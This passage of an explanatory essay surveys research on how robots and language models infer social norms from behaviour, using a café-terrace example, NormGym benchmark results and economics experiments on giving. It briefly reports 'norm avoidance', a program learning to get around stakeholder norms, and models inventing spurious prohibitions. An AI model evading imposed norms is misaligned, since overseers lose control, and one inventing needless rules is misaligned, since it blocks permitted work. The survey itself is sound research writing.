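| 0.25, 0.75 | Went round by the centre | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| 0.08, 0.92 | Went round by the far side | 0.082, 0.898 | 0 |
| 0.06, 0.94 | Kept away from both | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

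In the first three cases, the program reproduced the agent's behaviour exactly, though not its exact weights. In the fourth, it made the same mistake as the café assistant. The agent gave the good cell a small positive weight but avoided it, because from there it would slip into the bad cell about once in 15 moves. The program instead inferred a slight aversion to the good cell.

Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that the value they chose for $\beta$ is responsible. A better value might remove the aversion, but it could not restore the attraction, because by their analysis an agent with these weights behaves like one that gives the good cell no weight.

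The program can't separate wants from rules, because both are entries on one list and the engineer decides which to call norms. If the list contained "sit in the sun" and "never sit on the terrace", a large weight on the second would show only that something keeps Berta off the terrace, whether a rule or her own preference. Still, the list can represent both entries separately, which a single value for the terrace can't. Calculation time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes their implementation impractical for real systems.

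### A robot that people can tell off

A cleaning robot that reaches for a mug may hear "Don't, that's Casey's!" According to Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, the speaker conveys that the mug belongs to Casey and that this is why the robot should not pick it up. Their system learns from such remarks instead of from watching what people do.

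The system stores readable rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", meaning the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns. When a person forbids an action on an object, the system looks for a general rule that covers that case but no actions people have allowed. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the system narrows the rule. People can also state rules directly.

The system also reasons from rules back to facts. Suppose it gives a wallet a 25% chance of having an owner, and its only rule against binning things applies to owned objects. If someone then reprimands it for trying to bin the wallet, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 100%. If a second rule forbids binning half of all unowned objects, perhaps to encourage recycling, the chance rises only to 40%, because the reprimand has another possible explanation. A reprimand that doesn't fit the rules might also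 mean that they are wrong, so the system starts to look for new rules when more than 10% of the permissions it has received conflict with its current ones.

Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three owners. When it knew who owned what and had heard a permission or prohibition for every block, its rules were 99.5% accurate. With a quarter of the permissions and uncertain ownership, accuracy fell to 76.1%, while a system that assumed everything was allowed scored 58.3%. When it had to throw away every block that the rules allowed, it made about six mistakes, compared with 15 for a system that couldn't learn rules. In a filmed demonstration, a real two-armed robot called Baxter stopped clearing a table when a user said "No Baxter, that's mine!" and later refused another person's request to discard one of the same user's objects.

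The system makes no assumption about what people enjoy. It records a rule as a limit on the robot's own actions, separately from its task, so it cannot mistake obedience to a rule for a preference. It can still record a preference as a rule. One of the three rules in the simulation forbade picking up anything that belonged to one particular owner, and in a real office that might reflect one colleague's fussiness. The system cannot tell fussiness from a custom, but a robot clearing a desk should leave that person's things alone in either case.

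Learning about Berta this way would require somebody to scold the robot for doing things she must not do. Tan and colleagues note that the system learns only norms for its own actions, and they leave inferring norms from how people treat objects and one another to future work.

### When a fitted reward is enough

The wheelchair had the better test in one respect, since it drove among real people. It could also score any path, including one that nobody had ever walked. Scheutz and Little concede that chance events could put their learner in a situation its demonstrators never reached, where it would have no guidance. Weights also suit politeness in a corridor better than a list of forbidden actions, because a robot must trade a few centimetres of clearance against a second of someone's time. If the robot stays in the building where the recordings were made and its job is to fit in, it makes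 little difference whether people keep right from habit or because somebody once complained.

Mistaking a norm for a preference matters more when the norm depends on who is present. Suppose porters in a hospital nearly always make way for doctors. If the features don't include people's jobs, the recordings show two people meeting, and either seems equally likely to step aside. A robot porter that followed the fitted model would then get in a doctor's way half the time. An engineer can add a feature for meeting a doctor, and the new weight will fit well. But if the robot gives way to the same doctor in a supermarket, it is following a hospital rule where the rule doesn't apply.

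The rules also differ between places. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) points out that a robot in a home should consider substantially different norms from one in a hospital, where it must recognise emergencies and never block the staff. Combining recordings from different places helps only if the features include the place. If people keep right in one building and left in another, equal amounts of data from both give the feature for side a weight of zero, and the robot prefers neither side in either building. This may cause only some awkward shuffling in a corridor, since Kretzschmar and colleagues' wheelchair revises its predictions five times a second.

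Rules can also depend on the past. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) simulated a robot that should care for a patient from when he consents until he withdraws consent. He signals only occasionally, so the robot has to act on his most recent signal. The researchers recorded correct behaviour, fitted a reward to it by IRL and had a robot act on that reward. In each of 500 trials, the robot acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of time steps, either giving care without consent or withholding it when the patient wanted it.

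They attribute the failure to memory, because the robot's picture of the present didn't include the last signal. This explanation is incomplete, because the picture did include whether the robot had just given care, so a robot could have behaved correctly by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. But the reward in this experiment depended only on the situation, not on the action the robot took in it. The next situation depended only on the robot's action and a chance signal, so giving care was worth the same whatever had happened before. A robot that maximises such a reward has no reason to vary its behaviour, and always taking the same action is wrong about half the time. A reward that also scored actions could have solved this particular problem.

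Someone who favours inverse reinforcement learning can reply that the designers should add the missing history to what the robot keeps track of. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that this would work here, but answer that designers would have to know in advance which parts of the past matter, which is nearly the same as knowing the norm. They concede that their alternative has a similar weakness, since it can only build norms out of facts that someone has taught the robot to recognise. An explicit rule can also be too literal. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, warn that the spirit of a norm often resists rigid interpretation, and a reward weight that other considerations can outweigh may sometimes come closer to it.

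Some recent designs combine the two approaches. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a program that learns its task from rewards while separate advisers judge its conduct using explicit norms and arguments about when each applies. The norms come from stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer or the law, so the program does not have to infer them from behaviour. Alcaraz also identifies a new problem, norm avoidance, in which the program learns to get around the norms, much as a driver might leave an empty box on the passenger seat to justify parking in a loading bay.

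## Can a learner infer a group's shared rules by watching it?

The café assistant has to learn the terrace rule by watching, because nobody will give it a list of the town's unwritten rules or scold it for where its customers sit. Unlike an observer who follows only Berta, it books tables for the whole town, so it can compare the women with one another, as the visitor on the square did.

### Five visits or five women

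The visitor learned far more from ten women than from ten visits by one woman. We can use her assumptions to work out how sure the assistant should become that a rule exists. Half the women like the terrace (+3) and half dislike it (−3), independently of one another, and a rule adds a norm cost of 6. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.10 that the rule exists.

Suppose one woman sits indoors on five visits. If there is no rule, she almost certainly dislikes terraces, and the chance of seeing this is about $0.5 \times 0.953^5$, or 0.39. If there is a rule, the chance is 0.89, because women stay in whether or not they like terraces. The likelihood ratio is 2.3 to 1 in favour of the rule, which raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.20.

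Now suppose five different women each sit indoors once. If there is a rule, the chance of seeing this is again about 0.89. Without one, each woman stays in with probability one half, so the chance that all five do is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. The evidence now favours the rule by 28 to 1, and the rule's probability rises to 0.76.

| Visits, all indoors | Probability of a rule if one woman made them all | Probability of a rule if each was by a different woman |
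|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Even the slow rise in the middle column depends on assuming that nobody dislikes the terrace by more than 3. A woman who dislikes it by 3 would still sit outside on about one visit in twenty, so a very long unbroken run indoors starts to suggest something more than dislike. If some women value the terrace at −9, dislike alone could explain even a very long run.

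The other women's bookings also change what the assistant should conclude about Berta. If the assistant ignores the possibility of a rule, it puts the chance that she likes the terrace at 4.7% after one indoor visit. If it allows for a rule, the chance is 38% when she is one of five women who each stayed indoors once, and 48% when she is one of ten. The chance never rises above one half, its starting value. Finding the rule stops the assistant from treating her obedience as evidence that she dislikes the terrace, but doesn't show what she likes.

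As before, the inference works only if tastes vary. If only one woman in ten liked terraces, five women indoors would raise the probability of a rule from 0.10 to just 0.19. The assistant needs a good estimate of how tastes vary among people who are free to act on them, and it can't get that estimate from the town whose rule it is trying to detect.

### A dislike that everyone shares

The calculation also left out a third possibility, that the women of this town all dislike terraces. The terrace may face a busy road, or they may have learned to prefer the shade growing up. If they share a dislike of −3 and there is no rule, the chance that five women all stay indoors is 0.78, compared with 0.89 under the rule.

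Suppose the assistant gives the rule a probability of 0.10, a shared dislike 0.10, and independent tastes without a rule 0.80. After seeing five women each stay in once, it should give the rule 0.46, the shared dislike 0.41 and independent tastes 0.13. Independent tastes have become much less likely, but the assistant has learned little about whether the women are following a rule or share a dislike. The chance that Berta likes the terrace is now 23%.

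Watching more women would not show whether there is a rule either, because a shared dislike of 3.7 keeps 97.6% of women indoors, the same share as the rule does. Nor would watching each woman over repeated visits. Under the rule, some women go out on 4.7% of their visits and others almost never do, but a town with no rule would produce the same records if half the women disliked the terrace at −3 and the other half at −9.

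The reason is the same one that made Berta's own log uninformative. Woman $i$ acts on $r_i - c$, so adding the same amount to $c$ and to every woman's $r_i$ leaves all their choices unchanged. By watching many women, the assistant can learn how their tastes differ, because $c$ cancels out of the differences, but not how much of their shared behavior comes from taste rather than the rule. To rule out a shared dislike, it needs other evidence, such as what the women do where the rule does not apply.

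One way round the problem is to assume that the learner already knows what people want. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, give each agent a total reward with a personal part and a part that everybody shares:

$$R_i(s) = R^{\text{individual}}_i(s) + R^{\text{norm}}(s)$$

They tested this with a game in which two players start at opposite ends of a hallway three rows wide and have to swap ends. The players win a bonus only if they arrive at the same moment, and they collide if they try to pass in the same row. In the norm-learning model, each player infers the shared bias towards certain rows that best explains the pair's moves so far. Pairs of people on Mechanical Turk changed their rows in 14% of rounds, close to the model's prediction and far below the prediction of a rival model in which each player predicts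 the other's moves and reacts.

Both players in this game want to reach their targets and have no reason to prefer one row over another, so a lasting pattern in which rows they use must be a convention. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that assuming everyone has the same individual reward simplifies the inference. At the café, however, the assistant is trying to find out the individual rewards.

### Testing a list of candidate rules

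Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots interact, call inferring a group's norms "norm identification". Early methods tended to assume either that agents nearly always obey, so a learner can infer rules from what nobody does, or that they often disobey, so a learner can infer rules from what gets punished. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that learns from both obedience and violation.

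In their simulation, agents travel between points on a network, and norms restrict their routes. A norm may require an agent to visit a certain point, for instance, or forbid it to go straight from one point to another. The method starts with a list of every norm of these kinds that the network allows, 1,932 in all. For each one, it keeps the odds that the norm holds, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms. After each observed trip, it multiplies the odds by

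$$\frac{P(\text{trip} \mid \text{norm})}{P(\text{trip} \mid \text{no norms})}$$

To calculate these probabilities, the method assumes that a traveller lists all the routes to its destination and decides whether to obey the norm. If it obeys, it removes the forbidden routes. Then it picks one of the remaining routes at random.

Suppose there are two routes to a destination, one through point B and one through point C, and travellers obey norms 99% of the time and otherwise pick a route at random. The probability that a traveller goes through C is 0.995 if a norm forbids B and 0.5 if there is no norm. Each trip through C therefore nearly doubles the odds that the norm exists, while a single trip through B cuts them to a hundredth. Forbidding B and requiring C produce the same behaviour here, so an observer could not tell them apart however many trips it watched. Cranefield and colleagues therefore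 scored their learner on behaviour instead of on the wording of its norms.

Their learner treated the 18 highest-ranked candidate norms as real in nearly every run, although the simulated society had only seven norms. After it observed 20 trips with 1% violations, 65% of the trips it would make complied with the true norms, and it allowed 96% of the trips that those norms permit. With 30% violations, the figures were 67% and 85%. Two older methods, built on the extreme assumptions about obedience, did far worse and usually forbade almost every acceptable trip.

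The learner gives the same result whether one traveller takes the route through C five times or five travellers each take it once. In both cases the odds of a norm rise about 31-fold, which would raise a starting probability of 0.10 to 0.78. The earlier café calculation, by contrast, gave 0.20 for one woman and 0.76 for five. The learner treats one traveller and many alike because Cranefield and colleagues gave every route the same weight in their experiments, so nobody in the simulation prefers one route. Their formula allows unequal weights, which could represent preferences, but an observer would need to know them in advance.

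A list of candidates also limits the learner to norms that someone thought to include. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms of any length out of smaller parts. The program starts with a random norm, repeatedly swaps one part for another, and tends to keep the changes that explain the observations better. The grammar gives shorter norms a higher starting probability and gives a probability of one half to there being no norm.

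Cranefield and Dhiman tested the program on a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks between three zones. The norm was to put a block in zone 2 straight after a red block went into zone 1, except that square blocks could go in zone 3. When the robot ignored the norm in at most a quarter of its runs, the program ranked that norm, or one with the same effect, as the most probable. When the robot ignored it more often, the program sometimes ranked the hypothesis of no norm higher. The search never settled into a stable distribution, so it was better for finding a good candidate than for measuring how certain that candidate was.

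This program also ignores personal preference. It assumes that a robot with several permitted zones picks one at random, so a robot that favoured zone 2 would appear to be under an obligation.

### Norms in a Markov game

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents acting over time in a shared environment, each with its own reward function. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) add norms to this model and call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. Unlike the earlier methods, theirs gives each agent personal desires as well as rules to follow.

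They represent a norm $\nu$ as a function that takes the record $h$ of what an agent has done and returns 1 if the agent has broken the norm and 0 if it has not. Each agent $i$ has a probability $P_i(\nu)$ that the norm is in force, and a cost $C_i(\nu)$ for breaking it. The agent then acts on

$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward. This is $r - c$ with a probability in front of $c$. A newcomer to the café town who likes the terrace, and who is 76% sure of the rule, would subtract 4.6 from her +3 and sit outside on about 17% of her visits. The cost in this formula comes from an inner motive to comply and applies whether or not anyone is watching, so it describes Clara, who stays in when the square is empty, better than Berta.

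The norms are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition covers certain actions and an effect they must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Agents pursue their own rewards while avoiding what is forbidden, and when something triggers an obligation, they switch to planning how to meet it.

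A learner in this world watches what the others do and updates the probability of each candidate norm separately:

$$P(\nu \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \nu)\, P(\nu)$$

To get $P(\text{action} \mid \nu)$, the learner computes how valuable each action would be to the other agent if $\nu$ were the only norm, then applies the softmax rule. It also assumes that the others already know the norms for certain, so it doesn't have to infer what each of them believes.

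In a simplified case, an agent stands beside an apple in somebody else's territory and can take it or walk on. Taking the apple earns the agent 1 and breaking a prohibition loses it 1, the values that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used. If no norm protects the apple, the agent walks on with probability 0.27. If a norm does protect it, the two options are worth the same, and the agent walks on with probability 0.5. Each apple that an agent leaves alone multiplies the odds of the norm by about 1.9. The learner gives each norm a starting probability of 0.05 and adopts it at 0.95, so the odds must grow 361-fold, which takes ten such apples. Their agents plan up to 20 steps ahead, so the actual numbers differ.

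The learner knows that every agent in this world wants apples, so it can recognise an apple left on the ground as a sacrifice. Bicchieri's remark that a prohibition usually has no visible effect on behaviour therefore does not hold here. An empty chair on the terrace, by contrast, looks like a sacrifice only to someone who knows that Berta would like to sit in it.

### What the learner assumes about everyone else

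The formula allows each agent to have its own reward function, but in the experiments an apple is worth 1 to every agent, and the learner is given that value. The equivalent assumption in the café is that every woman values the terrace at +3. One indoor visit would then favour a rule by 20 to 1, and two by the same woman would favour it by 403 to 1, raising its probability from 0.05 to above 0.95. If Ana had coffee indoors twice because she dislikes the glare, the learner would mistake her dislike for a town rule, as Scheutz and Little's learner does with dislikes in the supermarket.

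The formal definition of a norm also doesn't distinguish norms from shared preferences. An agent's starting belief in a norm is its probability that all agents comply with it at some minimum rate, so a habit that everyone keeps because they all want the same thing would meet the definition. Bicchieri's Pittsburgh residents, who all wear coats in winter because it is cold, would have a norm about coats. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe norms as shared constraints that people follow while pursuing their own interests, but only the assumption of known rewards lets the learner separate norms from shared preferences.

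Assuming that the others' goals are known may be reasonable for agents that have to fit in with a group, since in many environments the designer does know them. It's a poor assumption for a learner whose purpose is to find out what people want.

### Apples and a polluted river

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their method in a simulated world where agents collect apples. Apples grow back faster when there are more of them nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") followed up to five norms. A fourth agent watched them and acted alongside them for 300 steps. It considered 68 candidate norms, which the researchers generated by combining features of the world with different thresholds.

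The learner inferred most of the five norms with high confidence within the 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error without a model of rules need millions of steps. It failed to learn the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, giving it a probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed to do so in time, so the learner tended to infer that the duty did not exist.

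It also adopted many norms that nobody was following. The table shows its precision (the share of the norms it adopted that were real) and its recall (the share of the real norms that it adopted).

| Norms the others followed | Precision and recall after 75 steps | Precision and recall after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 and 0.09 | 0.06 and 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.24 and 0.37 | 0.18 and 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 and 0.25 | 0.32 and 0.83 |

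A recall of 0.83 means that the learner had found about four of the five real norms. A precision of 0.32 implies that it held about 13 norms in total, about nine of them false. These figures are rough because they come from averages over 13 runs. Precision fell as the learner watched longer, because it picked up false norms faster than true ones.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call this "over-learning" and give two causes. The first is that reasons unrelated to any norm sometimes keep agents from ever doing something. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that moving was forbidden at that level. The paper calls such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". A visitor who spent a rainy fortnight in the café town could make the same mistake and infer that the women were barred from the terrace, even if they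 were free to use it.

The second cause is the shortcut of updating each rule separately. Suppose two candidate rules for the café are "no women on the terrace" and "no women at tables in the sun", each with a starting probability of 0.10. Either rule would keep women inside. If the assistant considers the rules together, seeing five women indoors raises each to about 0.46, because either rule can explain the evidence without the other. If it updates them separately, both reach 0.76, as though each had to explain the evidence alone. The list of 68 rules had many such overlaps, including rules that differed only in whether the pollution threshold was 30% or 35%.

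A robot that over-learns norms may lose only a little time by avoiding a few harmless actions. But the false norms can also spread. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents to copy. Each learner tried out norms that it thought might hold, the others took its behaviour as evidence for those norms, and the group came to agree on some. Several of these served no purpose, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Similarly, a visitor who stays off the terrace because she suspects a rule gives the next visitor a reason to suspect one too.

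Prohibitions also passed easily from one generation to the next. When the researchers replaced ageing agents with new ones that knew no norms, the rule against overpicking apples survived with lifespans of just 50 steps. The group forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. A newcomer could learn the prohibition from all five other agents, but could learn a role's duties only from the one other agent in that role. Every ten steps, agents also redrew the set of norms they would follow, and often dropped a duty halfway through. The terrace rule is similarly easy to pass on, because a girl growing up in the town sees every woman there keep it.

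### What a scolding adds

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments study how an agent learns the content of a norm, using agents that never punish one another. They point out that designers can often build machines that want to comply. People are different, and their reactions to a violation give information that compliance doesn't. According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, sanctions provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it.

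Vinitsky and colleagues built learners around that evidence in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023), which studies artificial agents whose punishments are visible to the whole group. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe these agents as learning to punish in line with public signals, and say that learning from sanctions without an explicit model of rules takes orders of magnitude more experience than their own method.

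Cranefield and colleagues give a formula for how much a sanction should count. They assume that observers notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice. They also assume a 1% chance, at any moment, that someone punishes an agent for private reasons, such as malice or a breach of the punisher's own values. The judge in Tan and Ong's tray story would be an example if he objected only because he likes a tidy restaurant. With these numbers, a punishment is about 98 times as likely after a violation as after an innocent act.

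In the café, after seeing five women sit indoors, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.46 to the rule, 0.41 to a shared dislike and 0.13 to independent tastes. Then a sixth woman sits on the terrace. If someone scolds her, the probability of the rule rises to 0.93, because people rarely scold a woman for sitting somewhere that all the women dislike. If nobody reacts, it falls below 0.01. A single visit to the terrace, with or without a scolding, distinguishes a rule from a shared dislike better than any number of visits indoors.

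These figures overstate how much a learner gains from seeing disapproval, since real disapproval is less consistent and harder to read. If townspeople scold only half the women who break the rule, and 5% of the people on the terrace get scolded for some other reason, the same scolding raises the probability of the rule from 0.46 to only 0.58. Cranefield and colleagues assume that an observer can't tell which norm a punishment enforces. A woman scolded on the terrace, for example, may have offended by smoking or by sitting alone. In their simulation with 30% violations, adding sanctions improved the learner's precision but lowered its recall. They suggest that recall fell partly because private punishments made some innocent routes look forbidden. Yet in their conclusion they say that sanctions substantially improved recall, so the size and direction of that effect are unclear.

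A bigger difficulty is that sanctions are rare when people obey. With a norm cost of 6, a woman in the town sits outside on about one visit in 42, and with a higher norm cost the assistant might wait years to see anyone break the rule. If it does see a scolding, that is evidence that the rule exists but not that the town approves of it, since people also enforce rules they privately reject. Nor is it evidence of how much the woman herself likes the terrace.

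### A newcomer with 200 steps to learn

Today's language models have read a lot about human customs, so testing whether they can learn a norm by watching requires norms they can't already know. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 arbitrary norms for this purpose. Gillian Hadfield is a co-author, and the paper defines a norm much as she and Weingast do, as a public classification of behaviour backed by sanctions.

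The test takes place on a grid laid out as one of ten places, such as a café, a bank or a library. Six to ten agents move around it. The language model controls one of them, the newcomer, and a simple route-planning program controls the rest. The newcomer has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, but doesn't know the local norm. Some norms close a door or a seating area. Others govern when people may move, what shape a queue must take or which group may sit where. An agent that breaks the norm can carry on, but a red X appears on it for one step and it loses 20 points, twice what it earns for reaching a goal.

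At each of 200 learning steps, the newcomer sees the scene, the other agents' moves and any red X, then records its current belief about the norm. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer always has something to learn from. The researchers then freeze its final belief and test the newcomer in new situations where the shortest route to its goals breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it reaches every goal without violating the norm.

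| | Goals reached | All goals reached with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Planner that ignores the norm | 100% | 0% |

The gap between 44.0% and 90.7% suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol mainly struggles to work out the norm, since it usually obeys once it knows. Four smaller open models scored 3.3% or less. Li and colleagues also tested 50 people on half of the norms and report an 88.0% success rate. Because this counts only the best performance on each norm, it shows that people can solve the tests, but not that the average person beats the models. When the researchers moved the newcomer to a different layout with the same norm, Opus 5's score fell only to 51.3%, so what it had learned was not specific to one layout.

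The models' stated beliefs improved most after the newcomer itself had broken the norm, less after it saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that it must not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept its belief until it was penalised for a move of its own. Most people who took the test reported relying on watching others, or relying equally on that and their own violations.

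This is a serious weakness for the terrace problem, because almost all the evidence there is other people's compliance. A model that learns little from watching women sit indoors would find the rule only if it could break it. The assistant never sits at a table, and when it books one of the women outside, people stare at her. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did not fix the weakness. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same kind, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

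The models also inferred rules that weren't part of the norm. When the researchers split the final beliefs into separate rules, 43% of Opus 5's rules were spurious, meaning that the real norm neither stated nor implied them. Another 29% only repeated the task instructions. In one case, Opus 5 described the shape of a queue correctly but invented an exit route and several no-go areas. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules, including its own. The scoring also allows for extra caution, since a newcomer that avoids harmless squares still succeeds if it reaches its goals within 100 steps.

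Li and colleagues also tested whether success came from copying whatever the other agents did. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished, such as always leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight. The researchers say it never mistook the habit for the norm, but their appendix describes a case that comes close. When the norm was to avoid the bottom door, the model took the others' pauses as signs of rules about queueing and right of way, and failed to identify the norm about the door.

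An unpunished habit that everyone shares is the closest thing in NormGym to a shared taste. The model usually distinguished such habits from the norms the group enforced, which is encouraging. But it had red marks to guide it, and the eight norms were already easy for it.

NormGym does not test whether a model can infer personal preferences. The scripted agents have destinations but no likes or dislikes, and the score does not depend on what they would do if the norm disappeared. A model could therefore pass every test without being able to infer whether the agents that avoid the bottom door would like to use it. If that model worked as the café's assistant, it might correctly report that women in this town do not sit on the terrace, but keep booking Berta a table indoors after she moves to the city.

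## What evidence can separate a rule from a dislike?

From Berta's bookings at home, the assistant can learn only the difference between her taste and her norm cost. To separate the two, it needs a situation that changes only one of them, or a measurement of one that doesn't come from her bookings. Economists have devised several ways to get such evidence, mostly while studying why people give money away, but each relies on an assumption that can fail.

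### When the square is empty

Unlike the sunshine, the stares depend on who is in the square, so the assistant can compare what women do in company with what they do alone.

This could settle the question that watching the whole town left open, which was whether the women follow a rule or share a dislike. Suppose the assistant gives the two explanations even odds. If there is a rule, half the women like the terrace (+3), half dislike it (−3), and the norm cost of 6 applies only when others are watching. If there is a shared dislike, every woman is at −3 and no rule exists. Then one woman arrives at an empty square:

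| What she does | Probability under the rule | Probability under the shared dislike | New probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits outside | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.91 |
| Stays indoors | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.34 |

One visit outside is strong evidence for the rule, because hardly anyone would go out if they all disliked the terrace. A visit indoors is weaker evidence against the rule, since half the women would have stayed in anyway.

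Repeated visits by one woman also reveal her own taste. In the café formula, the log odds that she sits outside equal $r-c$. If Berta sits outside on 95.3% of her visits when she is alone and on 4.7% when others are watching, the log odds are +3 and −3. Being watched therefore lowers them by 6, and her taste is +3 if nothing else holds her back.

Clara keeps the rule in private too, and most people in the traffic-light experiment waited although nobody could identify them. If half the women in the town were like Clara, the visit outside would raise the probability of the rule to 0.85 instead of 0.91. If all the women were like her, the visit would lower the probability to 0.33, because women who obey the rule everywhere go out even less often than women who dislike the terrace. Behavior in the empty square can therefore be evidence of a rule only if people follow that rule because others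 are watching.

It also removes more than disapproval. A shy woman may hate being looked at in any town, whatever the rules, and she too will go out when the square is empty. Other people act differently in secret to spare someone's feelings. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox studied people who had to decide whether to repay someone who had trusted them with money. More of them kept the money when the other person would not find out about the betrayal, although the payoffs were the same. Li and Cox attribute this to concern for how much the betrayal would hurt. Berta might likewise stay in only because seeing her outside would upset her mother-in-law.

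The assistant also has to learn about the visit somehow. If Berta knows that the café logs where she sits, she may follow the rule even when no one else is there.

### Nine dollars to leave quietly

People who comply with a rule reluctantly may pay to escape the situation in which it applies, while people who are doing what they like have no reason to.

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Many dictators give some away, and an observer whose model leaves out norms would conclude that they like sharing. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested that conclusion on 40 students who had each decided how to split $10. The researchers offered each student $9 to leave the game before the other person was told about it. If the student accepted, the other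 person would get nothing and never learn about the money.

A student who cares only about how much money each person ends up with should turn down the offer to leave with $9. A selfish student could stay and keep all $10, and a generous one could stay, keep $9 and give away the other dollar. Yet 11 of the 40 students took the $9, as did 9 of 21 in a repeat of the experiment.

Perhaps the students left because an experimenter had offered them the option, or because they wanted to be rid of the decision. To check, Dana and colleagues had 24 other students play a private version, in which any gift reached the other person as an unexplained addition to their pay for a different task. Both reasons for leaving still applied, but only one student left. The students in the ordinary game had apparently left to avoid what the other person would expect of them.

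The researchers sketch a formula for this motive. A dictator who starts with $X$ dollars, gives $m$ and thinks the other person expects $e$ has the value

$$U = X - m - \alpha\,|e - m|$$

where $\alpha$ is her sensitivity to the expectation. Let $X$ be 10 and $e$ be 5. If $\alpha$ is above 1, she gives $5 and ends up with a value of 5. If $\alpha$ is below 1, she gives nothing and ends up with $10-5\alpha$. Leaving is worth 9 because it removes the expectation. She should therefore leave whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.2, whether she had planned to give half or nothing.

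By this formula, everyone who gave $5 only because of expectations should have left. In the two ordinary games, 17 of the 43 students who had planned to give something left. The other 26 stayed and gave, so they must have had some other motive, such as concern for the other person or a feeling that sneaking away was wrong. The private game is further evidence of such motives, since 13 of its 24 students gave money to someone who would never know there had been a choice.

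The participants were small groups of students at one university. Some said afterwards that they had kept all $10 because they thought people expected it of them, so keeping the money can also be obedience.

Berta has no envelope to refuse, but a bus trip could also show whether she likes terraces. Suppose the next town has a terrace with no rule, and the trip costs her the equivalent of 1. The trip is then worth $3-1=2$ to her, against 0 for sitting indoors at home and −3 for the terrace at home, so she takes the bus 88% of the time. For Elena, who dislikes terraces, the trip is worth −4, and she takes it less than 2% of the time. One bus trip thus favours a liking for terraces over a dislike by about fifty to one. If the fare rose until Berta took the bus as often as she stayed indoors, the fare would equal her $r$.

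This works only if Berta makes the trip for the terrace, not for the shops, and only if she is able to make it. A town strict enough to keep women off a terrace may also disapprove of their taking the bus alone.

### The flyer on the doorknob

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, applied the same idea to door-to-door fundraising and estimated the cost of social pressure in money. In 2008, fundraisers called at 7,668 households around Chicago to collect for one of two charities, a well-liked local children's hospital or a little-known hazard research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

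Households that enjoy giving should use the warning to be home, while those that give because refusing is awkward should use it to be out. Without a flyer, about 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered this by about 4 percentage points, and the flyer with the box by almost 10. The plain flyer hardly changed how many households gave, perhaps because similar numbers of eager givers stayed in and reluctant ones stayed away. The flyer with the box lowered the share who gave by about a third. Nearly all of that drop was in gifts of $10 or less, which is consistent with people giving just enough to end an awkward conversation.

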